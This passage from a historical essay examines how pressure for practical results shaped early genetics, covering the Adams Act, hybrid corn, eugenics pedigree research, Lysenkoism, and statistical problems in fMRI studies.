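As a result, each station was close to the farmers it served and far from Washington. Most horticultural work at the stations was variety testing, with some study of plant diseases and growing methods. Year after year the Secretary of Agriculture complained that farmers and state legislators misunderstood what the stations were for. In 1898 the secretary, James Wilson, reported that stations that merely taught farmers were weak and those that did original research were strong. State governments were thus pressing for usefulness while the federal government tried to restrain that pressure.

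In 1906, the U.S. Congress tried to deal with this by adding money for research alone, through *An Act To provide for an increased annual appropriation*, usually called the Adams Act. It gave each state an extra $5,000 in the first year, rising by $2,000 a year until the state's total, including the Hatch money, reached $30,000. States could spend the new money only on "original researches or experiments bearing directly on the agricultural industry", and no more than 5 percent of it on land and buildings. The Secretary of Agriculture had to certify every year that a state was complying, and could withhold its share if it was not.

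In principle, this arrangement was sensible for a young science. Congress still influenced the choice of subject, but it set no deadline for results and did not ask for a better crop. The arrangement seems to have made some difference. KSGenWeb's *Experiment Stations* says that the Kansas station reported its "purely scientific" Adams Act research in technical bulletins and published simplified versions separately for farmers.

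The demands did not stop, though. In speeches given between 1909 and 1911, station directors were still warning about political interference and about outside duties that took time from research. J. L. Hills of Vermont thought a director should be like Cerberus, the dog that guards the underworld, and keep away anyone who wanted to call the researchers out to other work. Congress had reserved money for research, but stations still had to protect their scientists' time. Without records of how those scientists spent their days before and after 1906, it is hard to say how much research the act saved.

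### How hybrid corn came about

Two people started the work for different reasons. Edward East trained as a chemist and worked at the Illinois station on corn with more oil or protein, to make better animal feed. George Shull worked at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory funded by Andrew Carnegie's foundation, and had no plan to improve corn. He began studying corn to test a criticism of someone else's theory of mutation, and counted the rows of kernels on each ear because they were easy to count.

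Shull and East both fertilised corn plants with their own pollen for several generations. The plants became weaker and more alike, and then the decline levelled off. When Shull crossed two of these weak lines, the offspring were vigorous again, and some yielded more than the corn he had started with. East, by then in Connecticut, had similar inbred plants but had seen no point in breeding from such weak stock. *90 Years Ago* (Crow, 1998) quotes a letter East wrote to Shull in February 1908, in which he wondered why he had been "so stupid".

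Shull could interpret the result because he knew the theory of the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen, who had shown that a crop of beans is a mixture of distinct pure lines. Shull reasoned that a cornfield is a mixture of accidental hybrids, because wind carries corn pollen from plant to plant. A breeder who picks the best-looking plants is therefore picking chance combinations of genes that break up in the next generation. Shull concluded that breeders should instead find the two lines that produce the best cross and repeat that cross every year. He set out this procedure in 1909. It was a change in practice, since breeders had until then judged a plant by its own qualities.

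East thought hybrid corn would never pay, because the seed had to grow on inbred mother plants, which were so puny that they produced very little of it. His student Donald Jones solved this problem in 1918. He crossed two inbred lines, crossed two others, and then crossed the two resulting hybrids with each other. The seed that farmers planted now came from a vigorous hybrid mother, so there was plenty of it, and the crop was only slightly less uniform.

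This "double cross" gave breeders a great deal of testing to do. Twenty inbred lines make 190 possible single crosses but 14,535 double crosses. M. T. Jenkins, a corn breeder, proposed estimating the double crosses from trials of the single ones:

predicted yield of (W×X) × (Y×Z) = (WY + WZ + XY + XZ) / 4

where each pair of letters stands for the measured yield of that single cross. The formula leaves out WX and YZ for a Mendelian reason. A double-cross plant inherits one gene of each pair from W or X and the other from Y or Z. For any one pair of genes, then, the four combinations in the formula are equally common and the two omitted ones cannot occur. So Mendel's arithmetic spared breeders a lot of field trials.

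But nobody knew why hybrids were vigorous. One explanation, called dominance, was that each inbred line has collected different harmful recessives, and a cross masks those of both parents. Another, later called overdominance, was that having two different versions of a gene is itself an advantage. A made-up example shows why a seed company might care which is true. Suppose yield depends on two genes, the pairs aa and bb each contribute 5 units, and AA and BB each contribute 10. A mixed pair (Aa or Bb) also contributes 10 under dominance, but 12 under overdominance.

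| | Inbred line AAbb | Inbred line aaBB | Their hybrid AaBb | Ideal pure line AABB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Overdominance | 15 | 15 | 24 | 20 |

If dominance is right, a breeder could in principle produce a pure line as good as any hybrid, and farmers could save its seed, whereas under overdominance no pure line can match the best hybrids. East and Jones accepted dominance in their 1919 book *Inbreeding and Outbreeding* and expected pure lines to replace hybrids one day. Yet hybridization was the only method of improvement they described. They pointed out that a seed seller who kept the parent lines to himself would have something like a patent, and they thought nobody would bother to improve corn otherwise. The seed trade's interest in hybrids prevailed over the prospect of pure lines, and by the 1930s, according to Paul and Kimmelman, breeders no longer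 discussed improving the open-pollinated varieties.

The theoretical question stayed open for decades. Overdominance came back into favour in the 1940s, but later experiments turned opinion against it again. The neatest came from a practical corn breeder, G. F. Sprague. He selected two separate populations of corn for how well each did when crossed with the same inbred line. Under overdominance, both populations should gradually accumulate the genes that line lacked and become more alike, so crosses between them should yield less and less. Instead, the yields rose. Each round of selection took three years, so Sprague had a preliminary answer in 1956 and a clear one only much later. Practical breeding had provided the land, the plants and the unusually long time needed to test the theory. Meanwhile, as Crow remarks, corn yields rose steadily whichever explanation breeders believed.

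Hybrid corn was slow to reach farms but then spread very fast. Shull announced his result in 1908, and anyone reviewing the project in 1917 would have found the method too expensive to use. The first commercial sale, a few bushels of seed, came in 1924. In Iowa, hybrids made up less than 10 percent of the corn in 1935 and well over 90 percent four years later. Crow thinks the main reason may have been the drought of 1934–36, which the hybrids survived far better than other corn.

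It is harder to say how much breeding contributed to the later rise in yields, since farmers also began to use more fertiliser, herbicides and better machines. Crow cites a 1974 side-by-side trial of preserved hybrid seed from different decades, which attributed 60 percent or more of the gain to genetics. He also reports that selecting open-pollinated corn for yield had barely raised yields before hybrids arrived, which counts against Berlan and Lewontin's claim that it could have done better. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because R. A. Fisher's methods for designing and analysing field trials spread at about the same time as hybrid corn, so selection of open-pollinated corn never benefited much from them.

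### Breeders who managed without Mendel

British Mendelians made even bolder promises. In 1910 the horticulturalist Charles Hurst told the Royal Horticultural Society that Mendelian seeds would be completely pure, with no more "rogues" (stray plants in a supposedly uniform crop). Rowland Biffen of Cambridge released his first Mendelian wheat the same year, and by 1921 *Nature* reported that his wheats made up nearly half of the national crop.

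Charnley (2011), in *Agricultural Science, Plant Breeding and the Emergence of a Mendelian System*, gives several reasons for doubting that Mendel deserves the credit. Biffen's early successes were followed by a string of failures before more good varieties appeared. Frank Engledow, his star pupil and successor, hinted in an obituary that Biffen had relied on his eye for a plant, as breeders always had. John Percival and Edwin Beaven bred equally successful varieties while remaining sceptical of Mendelism. These two come closest to a control group, but it is a very small one, and both men were talented. Rogues (plants that were not true to type) appeared in Biffen's wheat and even in Bateson's own peas.

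British geneticists did not necessarily waste the public's money. The John Innes Centre's *John Innes pea research begins* describes how Bateson, who became director of a new horticultural institute in 1910, had his staff follow up Mendel's crosses. The institute was meant to serve agriculture as well as genetics, but he could start with the genetics. After four decades of promises, a later director, Cyril Darlington, was modest about what genetics had done for breeders. He told a meeting of geneticists in 1944 that their science owed a debt to plant and animal breeding and might now get the chance to repay it.

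It also fits what historians have found more generally. Jonathan Harwood looked closely at the technical differences between breeding methods and concluded that Mendelian genetics could not have changed plant breeding very much until late in the twentieth century (summarised in Berry 2019, *Historiographies of Plant Breeding and Agriculture*). Hybrid corn is perhaps a partial exception. It owed a lot to Shull's idea about pure lines and something to Mendel's arithmetic, but after that it depended on crossing thousands of lines to see which pairs did well.

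Cattle breeders had even less use for Mendelism. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *A Cultural History of Heredity IV* (2008) includes "Heredity without Mendelism", Bert Theunissen's study of Dutch dairy breeding between 1900 and 1950. The volume explains that a Mendelian experimenter has to inbreed his stock, cross it, and then raise enough offspring to see the ratios. This is easy with peas but would ruin a cattle breeder. Partly because some breeders had no use for Mendelian methods, the biometricians' statistics survived in animal breeding even though the biometricians had lost their dispute with the Mendelians. After the Second World War, those statistics merged with genetics.

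### Did the market favour a simple gene?

Even if demand did not decide which varieties farmers grew, it may have influenced what geneticists thought a gene was. Allen (2014) argues in *Origins of the Classical Gene Concept, 1900–1950* that investors wanted farming to run like industry, with standard materials and predictable results. A theory of heredity as separate, interchangeable parts suited them better than one in which every part depends on the others. In 1906 a supporter of a bill to patent seeds said that "every seed is a mechanism as is a trolley car". Bateson similarly told growers that they could pull out one trait and plug in another. In 1908 Andrew Carnegie asked his foundation's advisers what use their scientific reports were "if the end be not economic gain".

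Allen thinks several approaches to heredity were already available and that people with money chose among them. This is plausible, but some of his own evidence casts doubt on it. Theories with hereditary particles were popular in the nineteenth century, well before money came in from farming, because biologists envied chemistry for having atoms. Carnegie's foundation also did not behave as his question would suggest. It had been supporting Luther Burbank, a famous Californian breeder of new fruits and flowers, but dropped him after Shull inspected his work and found no scientific basis for it.

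Corn is the best evidence against a strong version of the claim that the market rewarded explaining each trait by a single factor. Yield depends on more than one factor, and geneticists could make the dominance theory fit the facts only by assuming that at least twenty genes were involved or that some genes were inherited together. Corn was the best-selling product of early genetics, yet its breeders seldom needed to know what any one gene did.

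The historian Gregory Radick gives a different explanation for why the simple picture won. Weldon died of pneumonia in the spring of 1906, at forty-six. In a talk summary published by the Santa Fe Institute, Radick argues that if Weldon had lived to publish the book he had nearly finished, biologists might never have put a gene that determines traits at the centre of their science. On this account, the result depended on chance rather than on the needs of agriculture. Endersby admires Radick's history of the quarrel, but thinks he dismisses economic and cultural explanations by attacking versions of them that nobody has held.

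Radick also taught an undergraduate genetics course as if Weldon had won. Afterwards, his students were less inclined to think of genes as destiny than those on the university's standard course. But most of Radick's students were philosophy undergraduates taking a voluntary class, while the comparison group were first-year biology students taking a compulsory one. As Endersby says, it is almost impossible to conclude anything from the difference. Even a perfect trial would show only that one can teach Weldon's genetics, not that it could have won in 1906.

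The American dates are another reason not to give Weldon's death too much weight. By 1906 station scientists had been discussing Mendel for at least four years. A persuasive book from Oxford would have had to win over people who crossed plants and counted the results every day. They might have listened, since farmers know that plants vary with soil and weather. Farm demand probably favoured crossing experiments, which show Mendel's simple cases most clearly. This claim is narrower than Allen's, but it fits the evidence from corn more easily.

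### Money, promises and comparisons

Farming clearly brought genetics money and posts that it would otherwise have lacked. Congress set up the stations thirteen years before anyone rediscovered Mendel's work, when agricultural science had achieved little, so it was not rewarding a promising branch of biology. Allen lists many leading geneticists who worked at agricultural institutions or took money from farming interests, and he argues that the field would have grown more slowly without this support. Varno (2011), in *The Nature of Tomorrow*, adds that government livestock and crop projects exchanged ideas about inbreeding with academics who studied evolution. These exchanges produced stocks including the guinea pigs of Sewall Wright, who later helped found the mathematical theory of evolution.

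It is less clear that the money brought the paradigm any sooner. Morgan's group worked on fruit flies, which breeders had no interest in improving. The Carnegie foundation supported the group, but Allen dates its grants from 1915, the year the group's book came out. So the central idea seems to have come from people who were not working on breeders' problems, as Polanyi would have expected. Farm institutions provided more people to use the idea and more organisms to try it on.

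Some weak claims prospered because they were useful for raising money. W. J. Spillman of the Department of Agriculture said that Mendel's law, if true, was worth millions of dollars to plant breeders. Hays calculated that $100,000 spent on breeding would return $100 million a year. Such promises did surprisingly little harm to the science, probably because nobody required results by a fixed date. Bateson and Biffen both toned down their early claims without losing their institutes. Commerce did close off one line of work, the improvement of corn that farmers could replant, but this hurt farmers more than genetics.

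No country developed genetics without farm money, but France offers a rough comparison. The French seed company Vilmorin had 400 employees around 1900 and had been developing pure lines since the nineteenth century. Yet Charnley reports that Mendel's reception in France, Germany and the Netherlands was complicated at best, which suggests that commercial demand alone was not enough to make people take up his work early. The United States had a public network of salaried scientists, whose superiors asked for both better crops and the laws of heredity in the same questionnaire.

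## What happened when genetics was asked for quick social and farming results?

Charles Davenport, George Shull's director at Cold Spring Harbor, wanted to apply Mendel's laws to people as well as corn. He was a leading American advocate of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children. Paul and Kimmelman quote his call for society to destroy "the hideous serpent of hopelessly vicious protoplasm". They add that most members of the American Breeders Association cared more about hogs and beans than about eugenics.

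In his 1909 annual report, Davenport accepted that human heredity was an unsuitable subject for his laboratory because nobody could run controlled experiments on people. But, as Eugenics Archive's *Traits Studied By Eugenicists* recounts, he thought "the necessity of applying new knowledge to human affairs" was too evident to overlook. At this point the pressure for usefulness seems to have come largely from Davenport himself. Then, in 1910, the Harriman railway family paid for a Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor. John D. Rockefeller also contributed, and Carnegie's foundation later took over most of the cost.

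### How "feeblemindedness" became a single trait

The office collected family histories by sending questionnaires to college students and training fieldworkers to visit families. Micklos explains in *Eugenics Research Methods* that researchers then searched the family trees for the patterns Mendel had found in peas.

Much of the information was gossip. One fieldworker, Anna Wendt Finlayson, studied the Dacks, a family of Irish descent in Pennsylvania. William Dack had died almost fifty years earlier, but a few old settlers remembered him as a "peculiar, silly old fellow" who drank and stole sheep. Allen (2011) describes in *Eugenics and Modern Biology* how researchers drew pedigree charts from such reports and proposed Mendelian explanations for them.

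The most important of these traits was "feeblemindedness", a word that covered a wide and ill-defined range of mental disability. In papers published in 1912, Davenport treated it as a Mendelian recessive, like shortness in peas. If F stands for the normal factor and f for the defective one, only people with ff are feebleminded. The theory then allows the following:

| Parents as the fieldworker records them | Factors the parents may have | Feebleminded children expected |
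|---|---|---|
| Both normal | FF or Ff | None, or a quarter if both are Ff |
| One normal, one feebleminded | FF or Ff, with ff | None, or half if the normal parent is Ff |
| Both feebleminded | ff and ff | All |

In the first two rows, researchers could decide which factors the parents had after seeing the children. If two normal parents had a feebleminded child, researchers would infer that both parents were Ff. A single family could contradict only the prediction in the third row, and even then a researcher could reconsider whether a parent had really been feebleminded.

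Looking for affected relatives was a reasonable next step, but the office's search was one-sided. In *The Study of Human Heredity*, Davenport, Laughlin and colleagues discuss a feebleminded father whose own parents were little known. They advised that if these parents turned out to be normal, it would be worth searching their ancestors and siblings for affected people. Such a search will usually find someone if the definition is vague and there are enough relatives. The finding means little unless researchers search equally hard through families with no affected child.

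Even the ratios were harder to interpret than they looked. Suppose that two Ff parents have four children. The chance that all four are normal is (3/4)⁴, or about 32 percent, and a study that starts from affected children never sees those families. In the families it does see, the expected share of affected children is

0.25 / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 37 percent

A raw count of exactly one quarter, which looks like a perfect Mendelian result, would therefore be evidence against the theory.

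Finally, a pedigree cannot separate what parents pass on biologically from what they pass on by living with their children. In 1916 Davenport published family trees that supposedly showed the inheritance of pellagra, a disease caused by a poor diet. Three years later he attributed love of the sea in the families of naval officers to a recessive trait.

### Who objected, and who used the claims anyway

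David Heron, who worked in London under the biometrician Karl Pearson, made the first thorough attack in 1913. He accused the Americans of collecting data with a bias towards Mendelism and of contradicting themselves. They described people with one defective factor as normal in some places and as intermediate in others, and claimed Mendelian ratios that their own figures did not show. Heron was a committed eugenicist and feared that careless work would discredit eugenics.

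American geneticists were slower to object in public. The zoologist H. S. Jennings criticised the eugenicists in 1924, and T. H. Morgan followed in 1925. Morgan thought it "extravagant" to claim a single factor for feeblemindedness before anyone could say where the condition began and ended. He also pointed out that families with long records of crime and drunkenness had lived in conditions that might ruin an average family. Jennings attacked the eugenicists' assumption that each trait has its own gene, which he said most knowledgeable geneticists had given up ten to fifteen years earlier.

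Meanwhile Harry Laughlin, the office's superintendent, was advising Congress on immigration. In 1921 he had asked prisons to list their inmates by nationality, and then compared each group's share of prisoners with its share of the population. Southern and eastern Europeans appeared unusually criminal. In 1924 Joseph Gilman, who taught business administration at Pittsburgh, found three flaws in the comparison. Laughlin had not corrected for age or sex, though prisoners are mostly young men and so were many recent immigrants. He had compared prisoners from 1921 with a census from 1910, before many of the immigrants arrived. Prisons in the north-east, where European immigrants were concentrated, had also answered his questionnaire more often than prisons elsewhere.

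Jennings sent the same congressional committee written testimony against Laughlin's claims. But in 1924 Congress passed a law that sharply restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Laughlin also wrote a model law for compulsory sterilisation, which Virginia drew on for its own. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927. In total, American states sterilised about 60,000 people under such laws.

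It is hard to say how much of this the research caused. Indiana passed a sterilisation law in 1907, three years before the Eugenics Record Office opened, and Congress had already set immigration quotas in 1921. Many legislators evidently wanted these policies anyway, and the office gave them a scientific reason. Legislators who restrict immigration based on a bad pedigree never get a result that exposes the mistake, as farmers do when they harvest a crop grown from bad seed.

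Pearson's laboratory shared Davenport's aim of improving the population, but its work was more cautious and statistical, so wanting to be useful did not by itself produce careless pedigrees. The American movement was more involved in politics. Its journal, *Eugenical News*, published articles on race, immigration and sterilisation, which Pearson's journal did not. The comparison is rough, because Pearson's group distrusted Mendelism and had its own reasons to look for mistakes in Mendelian work.

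### New wheat in four years, or in two

In the Soviet Union, demand for practical results at first helped genetics. Nikolai Vavilov, a plant scientist who had studied with Bateson in England, collected seeds around the world in the hope of ending hunger. The government supported him generously. By 1934, according to Janick's *Nikolai Ivanovich Vavilov*, he had set up more than 400 research institutes and experiment stations with a staff of 20,000.

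But at the end of the 1920s Stalin forced peasants into collective farms, which threw agriculture into crisis, and officials began to demand quick remedies. In March 1931 the Central Committee of the CPSU (b) (1931), the leadership of the Soviet Communist Party, called for strict planning of all research and complained that science was lagging behind practice. In the same resolution it attacked "bourgeois" influence on theory, so researchers faced demands for both usefulness and ideological loyalty.

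That August a decree on plant breeding required new crop varieties in four to five years, instead of the usual ten to twelve. Breeding is slow because the offspring of two different wheats carry a mixed pair of genes wherever the parents differed, and each generation of self-fertilisation only halves the share of mixed pairs. It takes six generations to bring that share down to 1/64, or about 1.6 percent. The breeder then has to test the new lines over several seasons and grow enough seed for farmers. Breeders can use a greenhouse to fit in an extra generation, but not to find out how a plant does in both a wet year and a dry one.

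Geneticists promised to meet the shorter deadline anyway. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, said he could do it in two to three years, and soon reported successes that *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) calls imaginary. The geneticists' promise was probably a mistake, because accepting an unrealistic deadline made it harder for them to explain why Lysenko's was absurd. *Varietal timelines and leadership challenges affecting the legacy of Nikolai Ivanovich Vavilov* (Cohen, 2021) lists the difficulty of explaining how long breeding takes among the problems that helped Stalin discredit Vavilov.

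### Vernalization on ten million hectares

Lysenko had made his name with vernalization. Farmers normally sow winter wheat in autumn. It needs a cold spell before it will form ears, but severe frosts can kill it. Lysenko soaked and chilled the seed so that farmers could sow it in spring. The effect was real, and researchers had studied it since the nineteenth century, but they had not found that it raised yields. In *Why dogma into science won't go* (Times Higher Education, 2005), a review of Nils Roll-Hansen's history of the affair, Jon Turney says that Lysenko's early experiments fitted what was then known about plant development. Lysenko also claimed that vernalized plants pass the change on to their offspring, which geneticists knew to be false.

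In November 1929 four Soviet plant scientists called vernalization promising and advised thorough testing before farms used it widely. Officials ignored the advice and in 1931 ordered farms to adopt the method immediately. Farms vernalized enough wheat for 43,000 hectares in 1932 and for 10 million in 1937. Yet by 1935 the method had proved very laborious, and sometimes harmful because it could stop seeds from germinating. Standard trials did not confirm Lysenko's results, and he rejected the use of statistics. By 1945 farms had given up the method.

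The ten million hectares are therefore little evidence of whether vernalization worked, because officials could increase the area by giving orders, and they did. This is an extreme case of yardstick pressure, in which obedience was measured instead of yield.

Foreigners also found the method hard to judge. In 1933 a newspaper article, *Treatment of Seed*, praised the Russians' pre-treatment of wheat as a great success. The same year, the British geneticist S. C. Harland found Lysenko "completely ignorant of the elementary principles of genetics and plant physiology", according to the 1949 article *Science and Politics*. Both judgements could have been honest, since Lysenko could have known very little genetics and still have found a useful way to treat seeds.

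### Vavilov's arrest and the 1948 session

Vavilov helped Lysenko at first. After the famine of 1932–33, which killed about six million people, the agriculture minister told Vavilov to support Lysenko's work, and he did so in good faith. By 1938 he was more openly critical. He told J. G. Hawkes, a visiting potato specialist from Cambridge, that Lysenko was lucky and intuitive but no scientist. In recollections printed in Loskutov's *Vavilov and his Institute*, Hawkes describes Vavilov as "always being harassed by the government for practical results" and says his budget that year was larger than before. Vavilov was nevertheless losing control of the institutions that decided how to use the money.

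The government had removed Vavilov as president of the national academy of agricultural sciences in 1935, and Lysenko took the post in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot twelve of the academy's fifty-two full members on false charges. In 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the head of government that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and a court sentenced him to death for conspiracy and spying. The state later reduced the sentence to twenty years, but he died in prison in January 1943, starved and ill.

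Soviet universities went on teaching genetics for a few years after his death, and *Lysenkoism in Biology* mentions that the main Soviet philosophical journal published an article against Lysenko as late as 1947. That October Lysenko wrote to Stalin asking for protection. He was then working on a wheat with branched ears, which he promised would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. Stalin replied that the only scientific theory in biology was that of Ivan Michurin, a fruit breeder who had since died and whose name Lysenko used for his own ideas.

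Stalin reviewed Lysenko's speech for the academy's session of August 1948. Lysenko held that genes do not exist and that organisms pass on characteristics acquired during their lives. Only eight of the fifty-six speakers defended genetics. On the last day Lysenko announced that the party leadership had approved his report, which made his views official doctrine. The state banned research and teaching in Mendelian genetics. Within weeks ministries were ordering universities to dismiss Lysenko's opponents, and officials destroyed textbooks and stocks of mutant organisms. Several thousand people lost their jobs or were demoted. Genetics did not fully return to Soviet education and research until after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also protected Lysenko, fell from power in 1964.

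### How much did the demand for results explain?

Demand for quick results explains much of Lysenko's rise, because officials wanted more grain at once and he offered it sooner than anyone else. It doesn't explain nearly as well why he lasted. If officials had simply wanted results, the failure of vernalization by 1935 should have counted against him. Instead, he blamed the failure on enemies, which suited Stalin, who was already looking for enemies.

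*Lysenkoism as a Global Phenomenon*, a collection edited by deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, includes a chapter on Nikolai and Boris Demchinsky, two inventors who preceded Lysenko. They promoted a technique for growing cereals, similar to vernalization, as a cure for Russia's food shortages. Their technique failed to win acceptance while Lysenko's succeeded, and the chapter examines the scientific community's behavior as part of the explanation. The comparison is not controlled, because the inventors worked under different governments, but it suggests that need alone did not determine whether such a technique was adopted.

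Usefulness protected Soviet physics from ideology. After 1948 party ideologists also planned a session to condemn relativity and quantum physics, but they dropped it because nuclear research mattered to the military. Geneticists had a similar defence, since farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed this out at the 1948 session, but the state banned the geneticists' theory and went on using their wheat. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had used genetic methods to breed a rust-resistant wheat, told the same meeting that he had followed Michurin.

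Weak criticism played a smaller part, mostly early on. The scientists who called vernalization promising in 1929 were already under official pressure, and Vavilov gave Lysenko respectability when he most needed it. But Borinskaya and colleagues report that most geneticists and agronomists opposed Lysenko, and by 1937 opposing him could be fatal. Ideology also helped him. Stalin already believed in the inheritance of acquired characteristics, and Lysenko fit the image of a peasant's son who had outdone the professors. Still, these factors could not have shut down a whole science without the state's power to dismiss, imprison and kill. Most of the lasting damage probably came from state terror, and the demand for quick results mainly determined who benefited from that terror.

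American critics faced no such terror and could speak freely, but legislators and donors could ignore them. The physiologist Oscar Riddle, who worked at Davenport's own research station, published the view in 1928 that conditions matter as much as genes. Ideology and usefulness are nearly impossible to separate in this case, because a finding was useful if it supported what its users already believed about immigrants and the poor.

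### What this says about fields without a paradigm

By the 1930s genetics had a paradigm, and Soviet geneticists could explain in shared terms what was wrong with Lysenko's claims. That did not protect them from a government willing to arrest people, though genetics continued in other countries. Because the field already had a paradigm, their case is not evidence about whether deadlines keep a young field from acquiring one.

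One part of the story applies to fields at any stage of maturity. A funder who rewards whoever promises the fastest results, and does not check whether they deliver, puts honest researchers at a disadvantage or tempts them to shorten their own estimates. The problem may well be worse in a young field, where even a careful funder has no settled body of experts to ask.

American eugenics is better evidence on that point, because the crucial papers on feeblemindedness appeared in 1912, while Mendelians and biometricians were still arguing over method. Mendelians could attribute Heron's attack on those papers to that dispute. After Morgan's group published its theory in 1915, geneticists had much firmer grounds for rejecting the pedigrees, yet the Eugenics Record Office stayed open until 1939.

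Their agreement mattered once a funder asked for it. In the 1930s a visiting committee that included the geneticist L. C. Dunn inspected the office twice. It criticised the fieldworkers' subjective judgements and then reported that the records were "extremely little used" and might never be of value. By then Davenport had retired and Laughlin was ill. The office's funding stopped at the end of 1939.

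## What did promised applications do to cognitive neuroscience?

Cognitive neuroscience faced far milder pressure than Soviet genetics did. Its critics could publish freely, and its researchers had encouraged many of outsiders' hopes for it. The field studies how the brain produces perception, memory, language and thought. It grew quickly in the 1990s, when a new kind of scan let researchers watch healthy people's brains at work. Companies, educators and officials soon promised uses for brain research in courts, schools and psychiatric clinics.

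### Patients, foundations and a new scanner

Much of the early evidence came from medicine. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes, and afterwards Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. Yet the psychologist Brenda Milner found that he got better from day to day at tracing a star in a mirror, though he never remembered trying it before, so memory was evidently more than one ability. Other surgeons treated epilepsy by cutting the fibres that join the two halves of the brain, and Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested these patients to find out what each half could do alone. The surgeons asked little of the field while supplying it with facts, much as Kuhn's metalworkers had supplied chemists.

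Money for a separate field came later, in 1989, when the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts started a joint programme to bring psychologists and neuroscientists together. The foundations did not ask for treatments, but the American government's reasons were more medical. President George H. W. Bush proclaimed the 1990s the "Decade of the Brain" largely in the hope of progress against brain diseases.

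Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), first used on people in the early 1990s, measures nerve cell activity indirectly. Active brain tissue draws in extra oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the resulting magnetic change. Each image contains between 40,000 and 500,000 small blocks, called voxels, and the scanner takes a new image every two or three seconds (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009, *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*). Because almost any task keeps most of the brain busy, researchers compare two tasks, such as reading words and looking at patterns, to find which voxels respond differently.

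They used the same kind of scanner but did not agree on what such a difference meant. Some thought that particular regions do particular jobs, such as recognising faces, and others thought that each job is spread over many regions. It was also unclear which kind of nerve activity drives blood flow. The most serious problem for practical uses was that many different tasks activate the same region. An experiment could therefore show that lying activates a region on average without showing that a person with activity in that region is lying.

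### How reliable were the findings?

With so many voxels, some will seem to respond by chance. Bennett, Baird and colleagues demonstrated this with a dead salmon in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, first presented as a conference poster in 2009. They put the salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. They counted a voxel as active if a response that strong would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. By that standard, one cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column were active.

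An image with 130,000 voxels will produce about 130 false alarms at that threshold. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, all the apparent activity disappeared. The salmon study is now a standard warning, even for researchers who study the insides of AI models.

Every major fMRI analysis package already included such a correction. Yet in 2008 only 74 percent of the relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* used one, and at one conference session only 9 of 42 researchers did. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers skipped it because they did not want to lose their results. Scientists who need publications may feel the same even when no one has promised a product.

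Vul and colleagues found a different error in research on emotion and personality, where some studies reported correlations as high as 0.96 between brain activity and questionnaire scores. Both measurements are too noisy for that to be plausible:

highest expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scan × reliability of questionnaire)

Reliability means how closely repeated measurements agree. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, which is fairly generous, a perfect relationship between what they measure would show up as a correlation of only about 0.75.

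Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and heard back about 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had searched for voxels that correlated with the questionnaire scores and then reported the correlation in those voxels alone. This inflates any real correlation and can produce a high one where none exists. Vul and colleagues used the same method to search 3,315 shares over ten trading days, and found some whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island. Researchers can avoid the error by choosing voxels with half of the data and measuring the correlation in the other half.

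A comment in the same journal, *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion"* (2009), called this a form of selection bias that was neither new nor unique to fMRI. The research had attracted new funding and a lot of press attention, but a researcher studying jealousy purely out of curiosity could make the same mistake.

Small samples made these problems worse. A study's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists. Button and colleagues (2013), in *Power failure*, explain that low power also makes positive results less trustworthy:

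share of positive results that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

where R is the odds, before the study, that the effect is real, and α is the chance of a false alarm when it isn't, usually 5 percent. Suppose one idea in five is right, so that R is 0.25. With 80 percent power, 80 percent of positive results are true, but with 20 percent power only half are.

Button and colleagues used 49 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier research, to estimate that neuroscience studies had a median statistical power of 21 percent. For another 461 studies, which looked for abnormal brain volumes, the median was 8 percent, though this isn't direct evidence about fMRI. Ioannidis (2011) had already found 142 positive results among those 461 studies, compared with an expected 78.5, a sign that researchers were reporting their results selectively.

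Power also varied widely around the median. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalyzed the 730 studies in the 49 meta-analyses by type. Median power was 32 percent in brain imaging, 50 percent in psychology and 11 percent in studies that tested a chosen gene for a link with a trait or disorder. Imaging studies therefore had low power, but not the lowest in neuroscience.

### Why individuals are harder than averages

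Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used scans of about 50,000 people to measure how strongly differences between brains correlate with differences in ability or mental health. The median neuroimaging study had about 25 participants. In their main sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation between one brain feature and one trait was 0.01. The largest correlation that held up in a second sample was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation between people.

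With 25 participants, chance can easily shift a correlation by several tenths in either direction. Two careful teams can therefore reach opposite conclusions, and journals that prefer strong results will publish whichever result chance made stronger. In samples of fewer than 500, only about 5 percent of significant findings replicated.

After strict correction for the number of tests, Marek and colleagues needed about 9,500 people to have a good chance of detecting even the strongest 1 percent of links. Scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, so scanning each person for an hour would cost about $9.5 million, compared with $25,000 for 25 people. This difference helps explain why most researchers kept their studies small.

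But 25 people are enough to map what human brains have in common, and researchers can learn a lot by scanning one person repeatedly. The trouble came when they used samples this small to explain differences between people.

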